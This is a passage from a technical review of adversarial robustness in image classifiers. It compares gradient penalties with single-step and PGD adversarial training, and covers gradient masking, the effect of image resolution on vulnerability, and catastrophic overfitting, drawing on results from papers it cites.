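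In other cases the bound is very loose, because the direction of strongest curvature may not point towards a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. There is also no practical exact formula to replace it. Ma and colleagues point out that maximising even the second-order approximation over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. They therefore enclose the ℓ∞ ball in an ℓ2 ball of radius √d · ε, which brings back the factor dε².

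Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, use the same expansion to argue that the random start of Wong and colleagues helps because it shortens the perturbation. With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues used, the average squared length of the perturbation is at most 79% of FGSM's. At 8/255, this lowers the average error bound modestly, from 1.5β to 1.2β.

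Nobody knows β for a typical deep network, but an attack can estimate the error of the first-order approximation directly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) defines γ as the largest absolute value of this error anywhere in the perturbation ball. The loss can then change by at most ε‖g‖\* + γ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimated γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. A cross-entropy loss of 10 means that the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.00005, so an error of that size makes the first-order prediction useless.

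Finlay and Oberman turn the same idea into a test for robustness. They replace the cross-entropy loss with M, the highest wrong-class output minus the true-class output, which is negative when the prediction is correct. If the first-order approximation underestimates M by at most ω, no perturbation within the budget ε can change the decision as long as M plus ε times the dual norm of its gradient plus ω is below zero. For example, if M is −0.65 and its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 10, the gradient term at ε = 8/255 is 0.31, so the guarantee holds only if ω is below 0.34. They conclude that a small gradient is not enough, because the first-order error must also be small.

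### Bends in a piecewise-linear network

In a ReLU network, each combination of active and inactive ReLUs gives a different linear formula for the raw output scores, which holds in one region of input space. The Hessian of each score is therefore zero wherever it exists, and within a region only the cross-entropy loss contributes curvature. A larger perturbation can cross into another region, and the input gradient at x contains no information about the formula there.

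The slope jumps at the boundary between two regions, so no finite β holds throughout a ball that contains such a boundary. If the slope along the attack direction rises by s at a distance r from the input, the loss at a larger distance t is s(t − r) higher than the first-order estimate. A series of small jumps acts like smooth curvature. For example, if the slope rises by 0.2 every 0.001 along the path, the loss bends about as much as a smooth loss with a second derivative of 200. In the earlier example, which had that second derivative, the omitted term at 8/255 was three times the gradient penalty.

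*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme case, in which each pixel value passes through a staircase function with 255 steps before reaching the first layer of a vulnerable network. The steps are flat, and a ramp one fifth of a step wide joins each to the next. The staircase changes pixel values by no more than ordinary 8-bit rounding does, so the network classifies images much as before and remains just as vulnerable. But the derivative of the staircase is zero at 80% of points and 5 on the ramps. An attacker who computes the gradient for a pixel on a flat part gets zero, even though changing that pixel by 8/255 moves it eight steps. Two ReLUs can build each ramp, so an ordinary ReLU network can represent this function.

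Goodfellow designed the example to defeat CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from gradients at randomly sampled points. It shows that a ReLU network can compute a staircase function, but gives no evidence that training produces one.

### Failures in one dimension

A single-step attack can be exact even when the loss is curved. If no entry of the input gradient changes sign anywhere in an ℓ∞ ball, moving each pixel value in the direction of its gradient entry's sign raises the loss all the way to the edge. FGSM then finds the true maximum, even if the size of the gradient changes a great deal. This holds for logistic regression, which is why the attack there was exact while the penalty was wrong. The attack fails only if a gradient entry changes sign within the ball or the loss is flat at the original input.

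The table shows four losses along a single input coordinate, where t is the distance moved, a is positive, and c is at least a so that the last loss is never negative. The one-step attack moves by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign at t = 0, or does not move if that gradient is zero.

| Loss at t | Gradient penalty | Rise found by the one-step attack | Largest rise within ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
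| a·t/ε | a | a | a |
| a·max(0, 2\|t\|/ε − 1) | 0 | 0 | a |
| a·sin²(πt/ε) | 0 | 0 | a |
| c + a·sin(πt/ε) | πa | 0 | a |

The first loss is linear, so all three quantities agree. The second is flat around the data point and rises only more than ε/2 away from it. The attack fails because the gradient at the data point is zero, even though a step to the edge in either direction would reach the maximum.

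Suppose the loss along one perturbation direction is a·sin²(πt/ε), where t is the displacement from the data point and a > 0. The loss is zero at the data point and at both edges of the allowed range, t = ±ε, but reaches a at t = ε/2. Single-step training and the gradient penalty both estimate an increase of zero, so they miss the entire rise. The second derivative at the data point, 2π²a/ε², is nonzero, which shows that the first-order estimate is incomplete. But the second-order approximation predicts a rise of about 2.5a at ε/2 and 9.9a at ε, where the true values are a and 0. Adding the second-order term therefore doesn't give the size of the worst-case loss, because that term also uses only derivatives at the data point.

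Single-step adversarial training and the gradient penalty give different results for the loss c + a·sin(πt/ε), where a is positive, t is the displacement from the data point and ε is the largest allowed perturbation. The slope at the data point is πa/ε, so the penalty, which is ε times the slope, is πa. This is about three times the true worst-case rise, which is a and occurs at t = ε/2. The single-step attack moves the input to t = ε, where the sine is zero again, so the loss doesn't rise. If a = c = 1, the single-step training loss is 1, the true worst-case loss is 2 and the penalised loss is 4.14.

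The weight updates differ just as much. Suppose a is an adjustable weight. The derivative of the penalised loss with respect to a is π, so gradient descent reduces a quickly, but the derivative of the single-step loss is zero, so training on the perturbed input does not change a. In Ororbia and colleagues' terms, the finite difference over the distance ε is zero, although the derivative it approximates is far from zero.

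Real networks show similar loss shapes after single-step training has collapsed. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient and found that it rose sharply close to the image, then fell rapidly. The average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient was 0.397 in a collapsed FGSM-trained network and 0.024 in an uncollapsed one trained with the same budget. The collapsed network resembles the fourth loss in the table more than the third, since its gradient is large and misleading. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also reports a loss that peaks in the middle of the perturbation ball. *SORA* describes a collapsed network, trained at a fixed step size, whose accuracy under FGSM is high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255.

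### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient at the data point no longer indicates where the loss is high, so weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives the criterion that the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Every loss in the table except the linear one fits this description. For two of them the gradient vanishes, and for the third it leads to a point where the loss has fallen back.

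If the loss is flat throughout the perturbation ball, a small gradient describes it accurately and is not masking. Masking can also occur when the gradient is large, as it does in Gomes's collapsed network.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes masking that a network learns from masking that a designer builds in, for example by adding a step with no derivative or randomising the input. The staircase is an example of built-in masking. Single-step adversarial training adds no such component, so any masking it causes must come from the learned weights.

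One sign of learned masking is that perturbations computed on a different network work better than those computed on the network under attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this for an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier that an earlier project had trained on single-step perturbations of up to 16/256. At that budget, a single-step attack using the classifier's own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%. The same kind of attack computed on Inception v4, a network with ordinary training, raised the Inception v3 classifier's error rate to 36.3%. The attack with full access to the classifier's weights was therefore the weaker one, so the classifier's gradient must have failed to reveal stronger perturbations within the same budget.

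### How training can arrive at a masked solution

In single-step training, the network's own weights determine where the attack lands. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for a sufficiently flexible network, the resulting objective has at least two very different global minima. At one, the loss is close to zero throughout the perturbation ball. At the other, which they call degenerate, the loss is close to zero at the point the one-step attack reaches but high elsewhere in the ball.

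A small change to the last loss in the table gives training a reason to move towards such a minimum. Take

c + a·sin(3πt/(2ε))

The slope at the data point is again positive, so the attack moves to ε, where the sine is −1 and the loss is c − a, lower than the loss on the clean input. Gradient descent on the loss at ε therefore increases a. When a reaches c, the single-step training loss is zero, while the worst-case loss, at ε/3, is 2c. Mixing in clean inputs does not prevent this, because the objective is then c − a/2, which also falls as a grows. Increasing a makes the input gradient steeper, whereas a gradient penalty would reduce a.

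Tramèr and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The average norm of the input gradient was 0.17 in their single-step-trained Inception v3 and 0.10 in the ordinary version, so the training had not flattened the loss around the images. The average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, and 7% on the single-step-trained network. (The paper's wording for the first figure is "within 19%" of the optimum, but the comparison with 7% makes sense only if both are ratios.) Even the ordinary network was therefore far from linear at this budget, and the training made the single-step attack fall further short of the iterative one.

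*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives a more general reason. Training against an imperfect attack minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This can push the optimiser towards weights for which the bound is very loose, because their training loss is misleadingly low. Minimising an upper bound has the opposite effect, because a loose upper bound overstates the worst-case loss.

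The paper extends the warning to gradient penalties. It argues that defences that minimise ‖g‖₁ only at the training points produce loss surfaces that curve sharply near those points, where the linear approximation is then inaccurate. The third loss in the table shows how this could happen. Its penalty is zero for every value of a, so the penalty does not prevent a narrow dip around a training image. The paper supports the claim by citing earlier broken defences and drawing an illustrative two-layer network, but it does not measure how often a penalty has this effect.

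Finlay and Oberman, however, reported no gradient masking when they used gradient-free attacks on networks trained with a squared gradient penalty. Their penalty was a finite difference, which compares the loss at the image with the loss a short distance away. A narrow dip in the loss around the image may therefore be less likely to escape the penalty, although the finite difference samples only one direction.

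Raghunathan and colleagues' own remedy is to control the gradient over the whole ball. Adding up the slope along the path from x to any perturbed input shows that the loss can rise by at most

ε · (largest ‖gradient‖₁ anywhere in the ball)

This bound holds at any budget and without any assumption about curvature. For both sine losses in the table, the largest slope in the ball is πa/ε, so the bound on the rise is πa. That is π times the actual rise, but the bound never underestimates it. Computing the largest gradient exactly is intractable in general. For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that they can compute and include in training. On MNIST, they trained a network with 4.2% error on clean images and a guarantee that no ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 could push its error above 35%.

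A degenerate minimum can exist without gradient descent being drawn to it. Pan measured the FGSM training loss along straight lines in weight space from a robust running average of the weights to the current weights. Where the current weights had collapsed, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the line and was no lower at the collapsed end, while robustness to ten-step PGD fell by at least 69%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the masked state because moving there barely raises the training loss. These measurements support the claim that single-step training cannot distinguish robust solutions from masked ones, but they are evidence against the idea that the optimiser moves to the masked solution because its loss is lower.

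### What one gradient step misses in a linear network

A single gradient step can fall short even if the raw scores are exactly linear across the perturbation ball. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input values. A perturbation δ then changes the scores by Jδ. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

g = Jᵀu

where u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For the cross-entropy loss, u depends on the current class probabilities, so a wrong class that the network considers very unlikely has little influence on g.

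Suppose a classifier has three classes and two input coordinates. The true class always scores 0, and the wrong classes start at −2 and −4. Moving the first coordinate by 1 raises the first wrong score by 1, and moving the second coordinate by 1 raises the second wrong score by 6. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.

| Perturbation | Wrong scores afterwards | Loss | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
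| None | −2, −4 | 0.14 | correct |
| One gradient step, (0.78, 0.63) | −1.22, −0.22 | 0.74 | correct |
| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | −2, 2 | 2.14 | wrong |

The gradient step divides the budget between the two coordinates because the first wrong class has a higher probability than the second at the clean input. But putting the whole budget into the second coordinate would flip the decision. After the first step, the second wrong class is more likely than the first, and a new gradient points almost entirely along the second coordinate, so a multi-step attack would correct the mistake. For a very small budget, the first gradient would still be the best direction, since the class probabilities would hardly change.

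*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2020) describes this correction as a power method. To find the direction that J stretches most, the power method multiplies a starting vector by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. Each round turns the vector further toward the directions with the largest stretch. In the example, the direction of largest stretch is the second coordinate, which J stretches by 6. A single gradient step is at most one round, and its result still depends heavily on the starting vector u.

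Their theorem concerns multi-step training and a different penalty, the operator norm of J:

‖J‖ₚ,q = largest ‖Jv‖q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1

Here q is the norm that measures the change in the scores, and it need not be the dual of p. When both are 2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J, which is 6 in the example. The theorem states that adversarial training with projected gradient ascent is equivalent to training with this penalty, computed by the power method, under four conditions:

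- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the scores on the clean and the perturbed input.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.
- The whole perturbation ball lies within one linear region of the ReLU network.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity before each projection, so that each new point depends only on the latest gradient.

The operator norm of J is the largest dual norm of Jᵀu over all score directions u whose dual norm is at most 1, while the gradient penalty uses only the u determined by the loss at the clean input. Penalising g can therefore fail to reduce a large stretch in J if the current loss gives it little weight.

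The theorem's first condition excludes the usual cross-entropy attack. The theorem also establishes equivalence only with the power method's updates, which may not reach the true operator norm. For example, computing that norm exactly is NP-hard for an ℓ∞ attacker and an ℓ2 distance between scores.

The restriction to one linear region is the most serious in practice, since a ball of useful size usually spans many such regions. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately if J stays nearly constant across the ball. In their experiments, J did stay nearly constant for networks trained with ten attack steps, but not for ordinarily trained networks. They also found that multi-step perturbations aligned strongly with the directions that J stretches most, and infer that one-step training and gradient penalties protect too little.

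## Experiments with small perturbations and varying image size

When the perturbation budget is small enough, single-step adversarial training and a gradient penalty should produce networks that behave alike. Lyu and colleagues derived this link in 2015 but did not compare the two methods experimentally. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so in 2019. They also enlarged the images to see whether trained networks become more vulnerable as input dimension grows, as the √d theorems predict for untrained networks.

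### Six training methods on one network

The test used many copies of one convolutional network for CIFAR-10. It has six convolutional layers with 64 output channels each, and a final fully connected layer. Each copy learned under one of six methods at a chosen strength ε:

- a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁ on clean images
- a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₂ on clean images
- an equal mix of clean images and one-step ℓ∞ perturbations of them
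- an equal mix of clean images and one-step ℓ2 perturbations
- PGD training with a random start and seven steps of 0.2ε
- a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017

To first order, the ℓ1 penalty and the ℓ∞ mix are the same objective, and so are the ℓ2 penalty and the ℓ2 mix. The cross-Lipschitz penalty has no corresponding mix. It is the squared ℓ2 norm of the difference between the gradients of two class scores, averaged over all pairs of classes.

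For every trained network, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the average size of the input gradient, the accuracy on clean images, and the vulnerability, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes under attack. The attack was PGD, with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. They plotted each quantity against the training strength.

In all three plots, each penalty's curve nearly matched the curve for the corresponding one-step method. The paper shows this match only in the plots and does not quantify the remaining difference. The PGD curves were also very similar. If the loss had curved strongly within the training budgets, seven-step attacks should have found different perturbations from one-step attacks and produced different networks.

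Plotting vulnerability against the average gradient norm gave nearly the same curve for all the training methods. The gradient penalties, one-step methods and PGD also had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths, probably because it weights all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes equally, whereas a penalty on the loss gradient gives little weight to classes to which the network assigns very low probability.

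Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the result with other attacks on ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty. They used one-step and iterative attacks in both norms, as well as DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that changes the network's classification. Measured vulnerability differed considerably between attacks, but for each attack it rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm.

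They also tried a variant of FGSM training that backpropagates through the perturbation instead of holding it fixed. It took longer and made no significant difference. This only weakly supports the envelope argument, since the sign function leaves almost nothing to backpropagate.

### Why the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties behaved alike

The two gradient penalties gave almost identical results once Simon-Gabriel and colleagues matched the budgets by their rule, ε₂ = √d · ε∞.

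Their explanation is that the entries of g behave like uncorrelated random values with mean zero and equal variance. If those values are normally distributed, the ℓ1 norm is close to 0.8√d times the ℓ2 norm, or about 44 times for CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 penalty is then about 0.8 times the matched ℓ2 penalty for every network, so lowering one lowers the other. Consistent with this, the average ℓ1 norm plotted against the average ℓ2 norm gave a nearly straight line, with the same slope for all training methods.

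The definitions of the norms do not guarantee this. With 3,072 entries, the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to about 55, when all entries have the same size. The two penalties would diverge if training concentrated the gradient in a few pixels for some images and spread it out for others. On enlarged images the relation stayed linear, but its slope did not simply grow like √d, so the account is only approximate.

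### The tested budgets and the standard ones

This experiment measured vulnerability with a far weaker attack than current benchmarks use. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, uses ℓ∞ attacks of the customary size 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Setting | ℓ∞ budget, share of pixel range | In units of 1/255 |
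| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged CIFAR-10 images | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| Comparison of training methods | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet benchmarks | 1.57% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 benchmarks | 3.14% | 8 |

Increasing the perturbation budget from 1.3/255 to 8/255 multiplies the gradient penalty by about 6 and the second-order term by about 38. If the second-order term is 5% of the penalty at the smaller budget, it is about 31% at the larger one. An error of 5% would be hard to see in a plot, so close agreement at 1.3/255 does not rule out a poor approximation at 8/255, where single-step training can collapse.

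In a later experiment, a gradient penalty fell behind adversarial training as the test budget grew. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained two versions of a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet. They trained one on clean images only, with an ℓ1 gradient penalty, and the other on images perturbed by three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack.

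| Test budget | Gradient penalty | PGD training | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean images) | 77.8% | 77.2% | −0.6 |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.4 |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.2 |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 4.5 |

The difference grows faster than the budget, as expected if the penalty ignores the curvature of the loss. But the comparison doesn't test the approximation cleanly, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues weighted the clean loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2 times the budget. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty was therefore as strong as the first-order theory prescribes for a budget of 6/255. They also point out that PGD training at a smaller budget might have done better on the weaker attacks. Under a different attack, with 100 PGD steps, the difference stayed below ten percentage points for all budgets up to 32/255, although both networks had little accuracy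 left at the largest of these.

### Averages and single images

Each point in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' plots is an average over many images, so the predicted and true averages can agree even when the predictions for individual images are wrong. For example, if the first-order formula predicts that an attack will raise the loss by 0.04 on every image, but the true rise is 0.01 on half the images and 0.07 on the other half, the average prediction is exactly right even though each prediction is off by 0.03.

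Input gradients vary a great deal between images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured them for an adversarially trained Swin transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The ℓ1 norm averaged 37 overall, but 11 on the images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on those where it succeeded. A network with the same average but much less variation could have a quite different robust accuracy.

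To guarantee that an image is safe, Finlay and Oberman need an upper limit on the first-order error, not its average. They estimated this limit by recording the largest error in each of many batches of images and fitting an extreme-value distribution, a standard model for maxima, to those values. This is only an estimate, because the sampling can miss the worst perturbation. The close match between the training methods is therefore good evidence that they affect a network similarly overall when the perturbation budget is small, but much weaker evidence that the approximation holds for any particular image.

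### Enlarging images by copying pixels

To test the effect of input dimension, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 by copying each pixel into a square block. The largest images have 64 times as many input values as the originals, so √d is eight times as large.

They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. All the networks had the same number of weights. On larger images, the filters use pixels that are further apart, so each filter covers about the same part of the picture at every size.

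Copying pixels leaves the best possible robustness unchanged, so any added vulnerability must come from the networks or their training. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, a classifier can replace each block with its average and pass the result to any classifier for the small images. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either, so the combined classifier is as robust as the one for the small images. The larger images don't allow greater robustness either, because an attacker can copy any perturbation of the small image into the blocks of the large one.

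After ordinary training, the networks for larger images were indeed more vulnerable. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes, so the greater vulnerability was not simply a result of learning the task less well.

The attack budget ε was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The first-order approximation was inaccurate even at this budget. On the 256 × 256 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in loss under attack by ε, which would give the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient if the loss were linear. The result was about twice the norm they measured at the unperturbed images. They suggest this might explain why PGD training works better in practice than single-step training.

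The perturbation budget is small for each pixel but less so for the whole image. Changing all 196,608 values by 0.08% moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for changing all 3,072 values of an ordinary CIFAR-10 image by 0.5%. The gradient norm still reliably indicated the rise in loss throughout training. However, a tight relation between gradient norm and vulnerability does not show that the first-order formula gives the correct size of the effect, because the relation would be equally tight if the formula were off by a constant factor of two.

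### How PGD training removes the dependence on size

Stronger PGD training made the gradient grow more slowly with √d, and at high enough strengths the growth disappeared. Moderate strengths slowed the growth with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth had nearly disappeared. For a given clean accuracy, PGD-trained networks were equally vulnerable at all four image sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32.

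The paper reports that accuracy starts to fall at a perturbation strength of about 0.0005 in its normalised units. By its own conversion, that is only about 0.03/255, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 and kept 87% clean accuracy. The printed value may be in different units, so the order of events is safer to rely on than the number.

Shafahi and colleagues found the same recovery on MNIST digits enlarged by copying pixels. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as it would for the best possible classifier.

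After ordinary training, the vulnerability may come from the untrained weight components described earlier, which are perpendicular to the subspace that contains the training images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, give a lower bound on the gradient that these components leave in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the images have d input values, of which ℓ dimensions are perpendicular to the subspace, and k of the network's m hidden neurons are active, the perpendicular part of the score's gradient almost certainly has an ℓ2 norm of at least

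√(kℓ / (2md))

With half the neurons active, this lower bound is 0.43 for CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 × 64 and 0.50 for 256 × 256. It hardly changes with image size, and training on clean images cannot lower it. If this part of the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, its ℓ1 norm grows like √d.

This theorem does not cover convolutional networks either, but it may be relevant to more than images with copied pixels. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images also lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, with 98 of the 3,072 possible directions accounting for 90% of their variance.

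### Gradients on training and test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grow with image size only on images the network has not seen. After about 50 passes through the training data, the gradients on training images kept shrinking and no longer depended on image size, even without PGD training. On test images, the gradients kept growing and scaled like √d. The researchers suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation.

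Part of the gap probably arises because a network usually becomes very confident about its training images, and confident correct predictions have small gradients. On the test images, the average loss started to rise after about 40 to 50 passes, although the error rate was still falling. This happens when the network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, which have large gradients.

But confidence alone cannot explain why vulnerability on the test images rose with the loss, because scaling up a network's scores makes it more confident without changing which decisions an attack can flip. Networks saved when the test loss was lowest were considerably less vulnerable and slightly less accurate than the same networks at the end of training.

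Single-step adversarial training and a gradient penalty both act only on the training images, so even if they are exactly equivalent there, they can still leave large gradients on new images.

### Photographs at several resolutions

Enlarging images by copying pixels isolates the effect of dimension, but real photographs gain detail at higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore built a dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels and shrank them to make smaller versions. They merged similar ImageNet classes into twelve broad classes: ball, car, cat, dog, elephant, fish, monkey, plane, ship, string instrument, truck and wind instrument.

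Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before. With PGD training, the full-size photographs gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones. The networks could use the extra detail, so PGD training was not merely equivalent to shrinking the images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with larger images and a wider range of networks. They shrank photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side in three datasets:

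- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the classifier must identify which of ten image generators made each one.

The experiments used three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each had four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG-compressed input, and with a denoising step. Across all datasets and resolutions, this made 192 trained networks.

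The attack took small steps up the gradient, with no effective budget, until the decision changed. For each network, the researchers recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to change the decision on 90% of the correctly classified test images. The table shows the square root of this value, in units of 1/255, for the most robust network at each image size.

| Dataset | Typical pixel change at 64 × 64 | Typical pixel change at 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
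| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 22-fold |

Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class needed larger changes, but these also shrank as resolution increased. For VegSeed, the average mean squared change fell 26-fold.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not compare these figures with the √d theorems, but their tables allow a rough comparison. If the ℓ2 norm of the score's gradient and the typical margin between scores do not depend on image size, then neither does the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. The mean squared change, which is the square of that distance divided by d, is then proportional to 1/d. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, d grows 39-fold, so the mean squared change should fall by the same factor.

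The falls in the table are all smaller than the simple theory predicts. Converted to ℓ2 distances, the perturbations grew from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.3 for ResynthDB. They would have had to grow more than sixfold to keep the change per pixel the same, so the most robust networks still lost robustness as image size increased.

The table is regular partly because it uses the best network at each size, which for ResynthDB was a different type at 64, 256 and 400 pixels. Results for individual networks varied far more, and no single power of d describes them all. For adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB, the mean squared change fell 342-fold, so even the ℓ2 distance shrank to a third. For undefended ResNet-50, it fell 8-fold on Food-30 and 132-fold on ResynthDB. The researchers suggest that dimension matters more when a task depends on weak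 cues, as identifying image generators probably does.

The CLIP classifier further complicates the interpretation because it resizes every image to 224 × 224 before processing it, so its network always receives the same number of input values. Yet on Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version was 6.5 times smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. Part of the effect may therefore come from how many values the attacker can change. An attacker who can change only a 64 × 64 image controls 12,288 values, and after enlargement these produce only smooth changes in the network's input.

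Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause of the vulnerability open, but half of the block-averaging argument for copied pixels also holds for real photographs. A classifier can always shrink a large photograph by averaging blocks and pass it to a robust classifier for small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change or the largest change, so the best possible classifier for large photographs is at least as robust as the best one for their shrunken versions. This suggests that the fall in robustness comes from the networks and their training rather than from the photographs, although the argument does not carry over exactly because the study shrank its images by interpolation instead of block averaging.

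## Training runs in which single-step adversarial training collapses

In tests with a perturbation limit of 1.3/255, single-step training and a gradient penalty produced nearly identical networks. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a network trained with the single-step method often gains robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then loses all of it within one epoch.

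### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and defined it as a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy under PGD on the training images. A collapsed network has overfitted to the attack used in training, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones.

"Fast is better than free" reports that plain FGSM training with perturbations of up to 8/255 ended with 85% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Stopping the run just before the collapse preserved 39% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was then only 71%. Starting from a random perturbation prevented the collapse with a step of 10/255, but not with a step of 16/255, which pushes every pixel's perturbation to the edge of its allowed range.

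Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM perturbations lack variety. FGSM moves inputs only to the corners of the ℓ∞ box, so the network might learn to resist perturbations only there. In support, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie between the centre and the edge of the box.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing the perturbations from ten-step PGD training to the corners. Over five runs, robust accuracy averaged 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners is therefore harmless if the attack finds a good corner. They also matched the benefit of the random start by shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 instead.

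### Gradient alignment before and after the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Training collapsed around epoch 23 of 30.

| Measurement on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
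| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point in its perturbation ball. It is 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout the ball, and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

If the entries of the two gradients are roughly jointly normal, a cosine of 0.95 means that their signs agree for about 90% of pixel values. An FGSM step computed from one gradient then achieves 95% of the largest first-order increase in loss possible under the other. At a cosine of 0.05, the signs agree for 52% of pixel values, and the step achieves only 5% of that increase.

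Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so PGD's extra steps raised the loss very little. The first-order approximation was good enough to find a nearly worst-case perturbation. It then stopped being good enough within one epoch, and the network classified FGSM-perturbed images about as well as clean ones.

Alignment depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. In logistic regression, it is 1 at every budget even though the gradient penalty underestimates the worst-case loss. High alignment is therefore evidence that FGSM finds the right perturbation, but not that ε‖g‖₁ gives the right increase in loss. The random points used to compute alignment are also only about 58% as far from the image in ℓ2 distance as the corners of the ℓ∞ ball.

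Training produces the failing state. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 at initialisation, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer has an alignment of at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and many image patches. Training can also collapse with two attack steps. At 16/255, training with two-step PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while ten-step training gave 33.2%.

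### A collapse that depends on one filter

The same researchers reproduced the failure in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters followed by ReLUs and a fully connected layer. Under FGSM training at 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6, and PGD accuracy and alignment again dropped at the same time.

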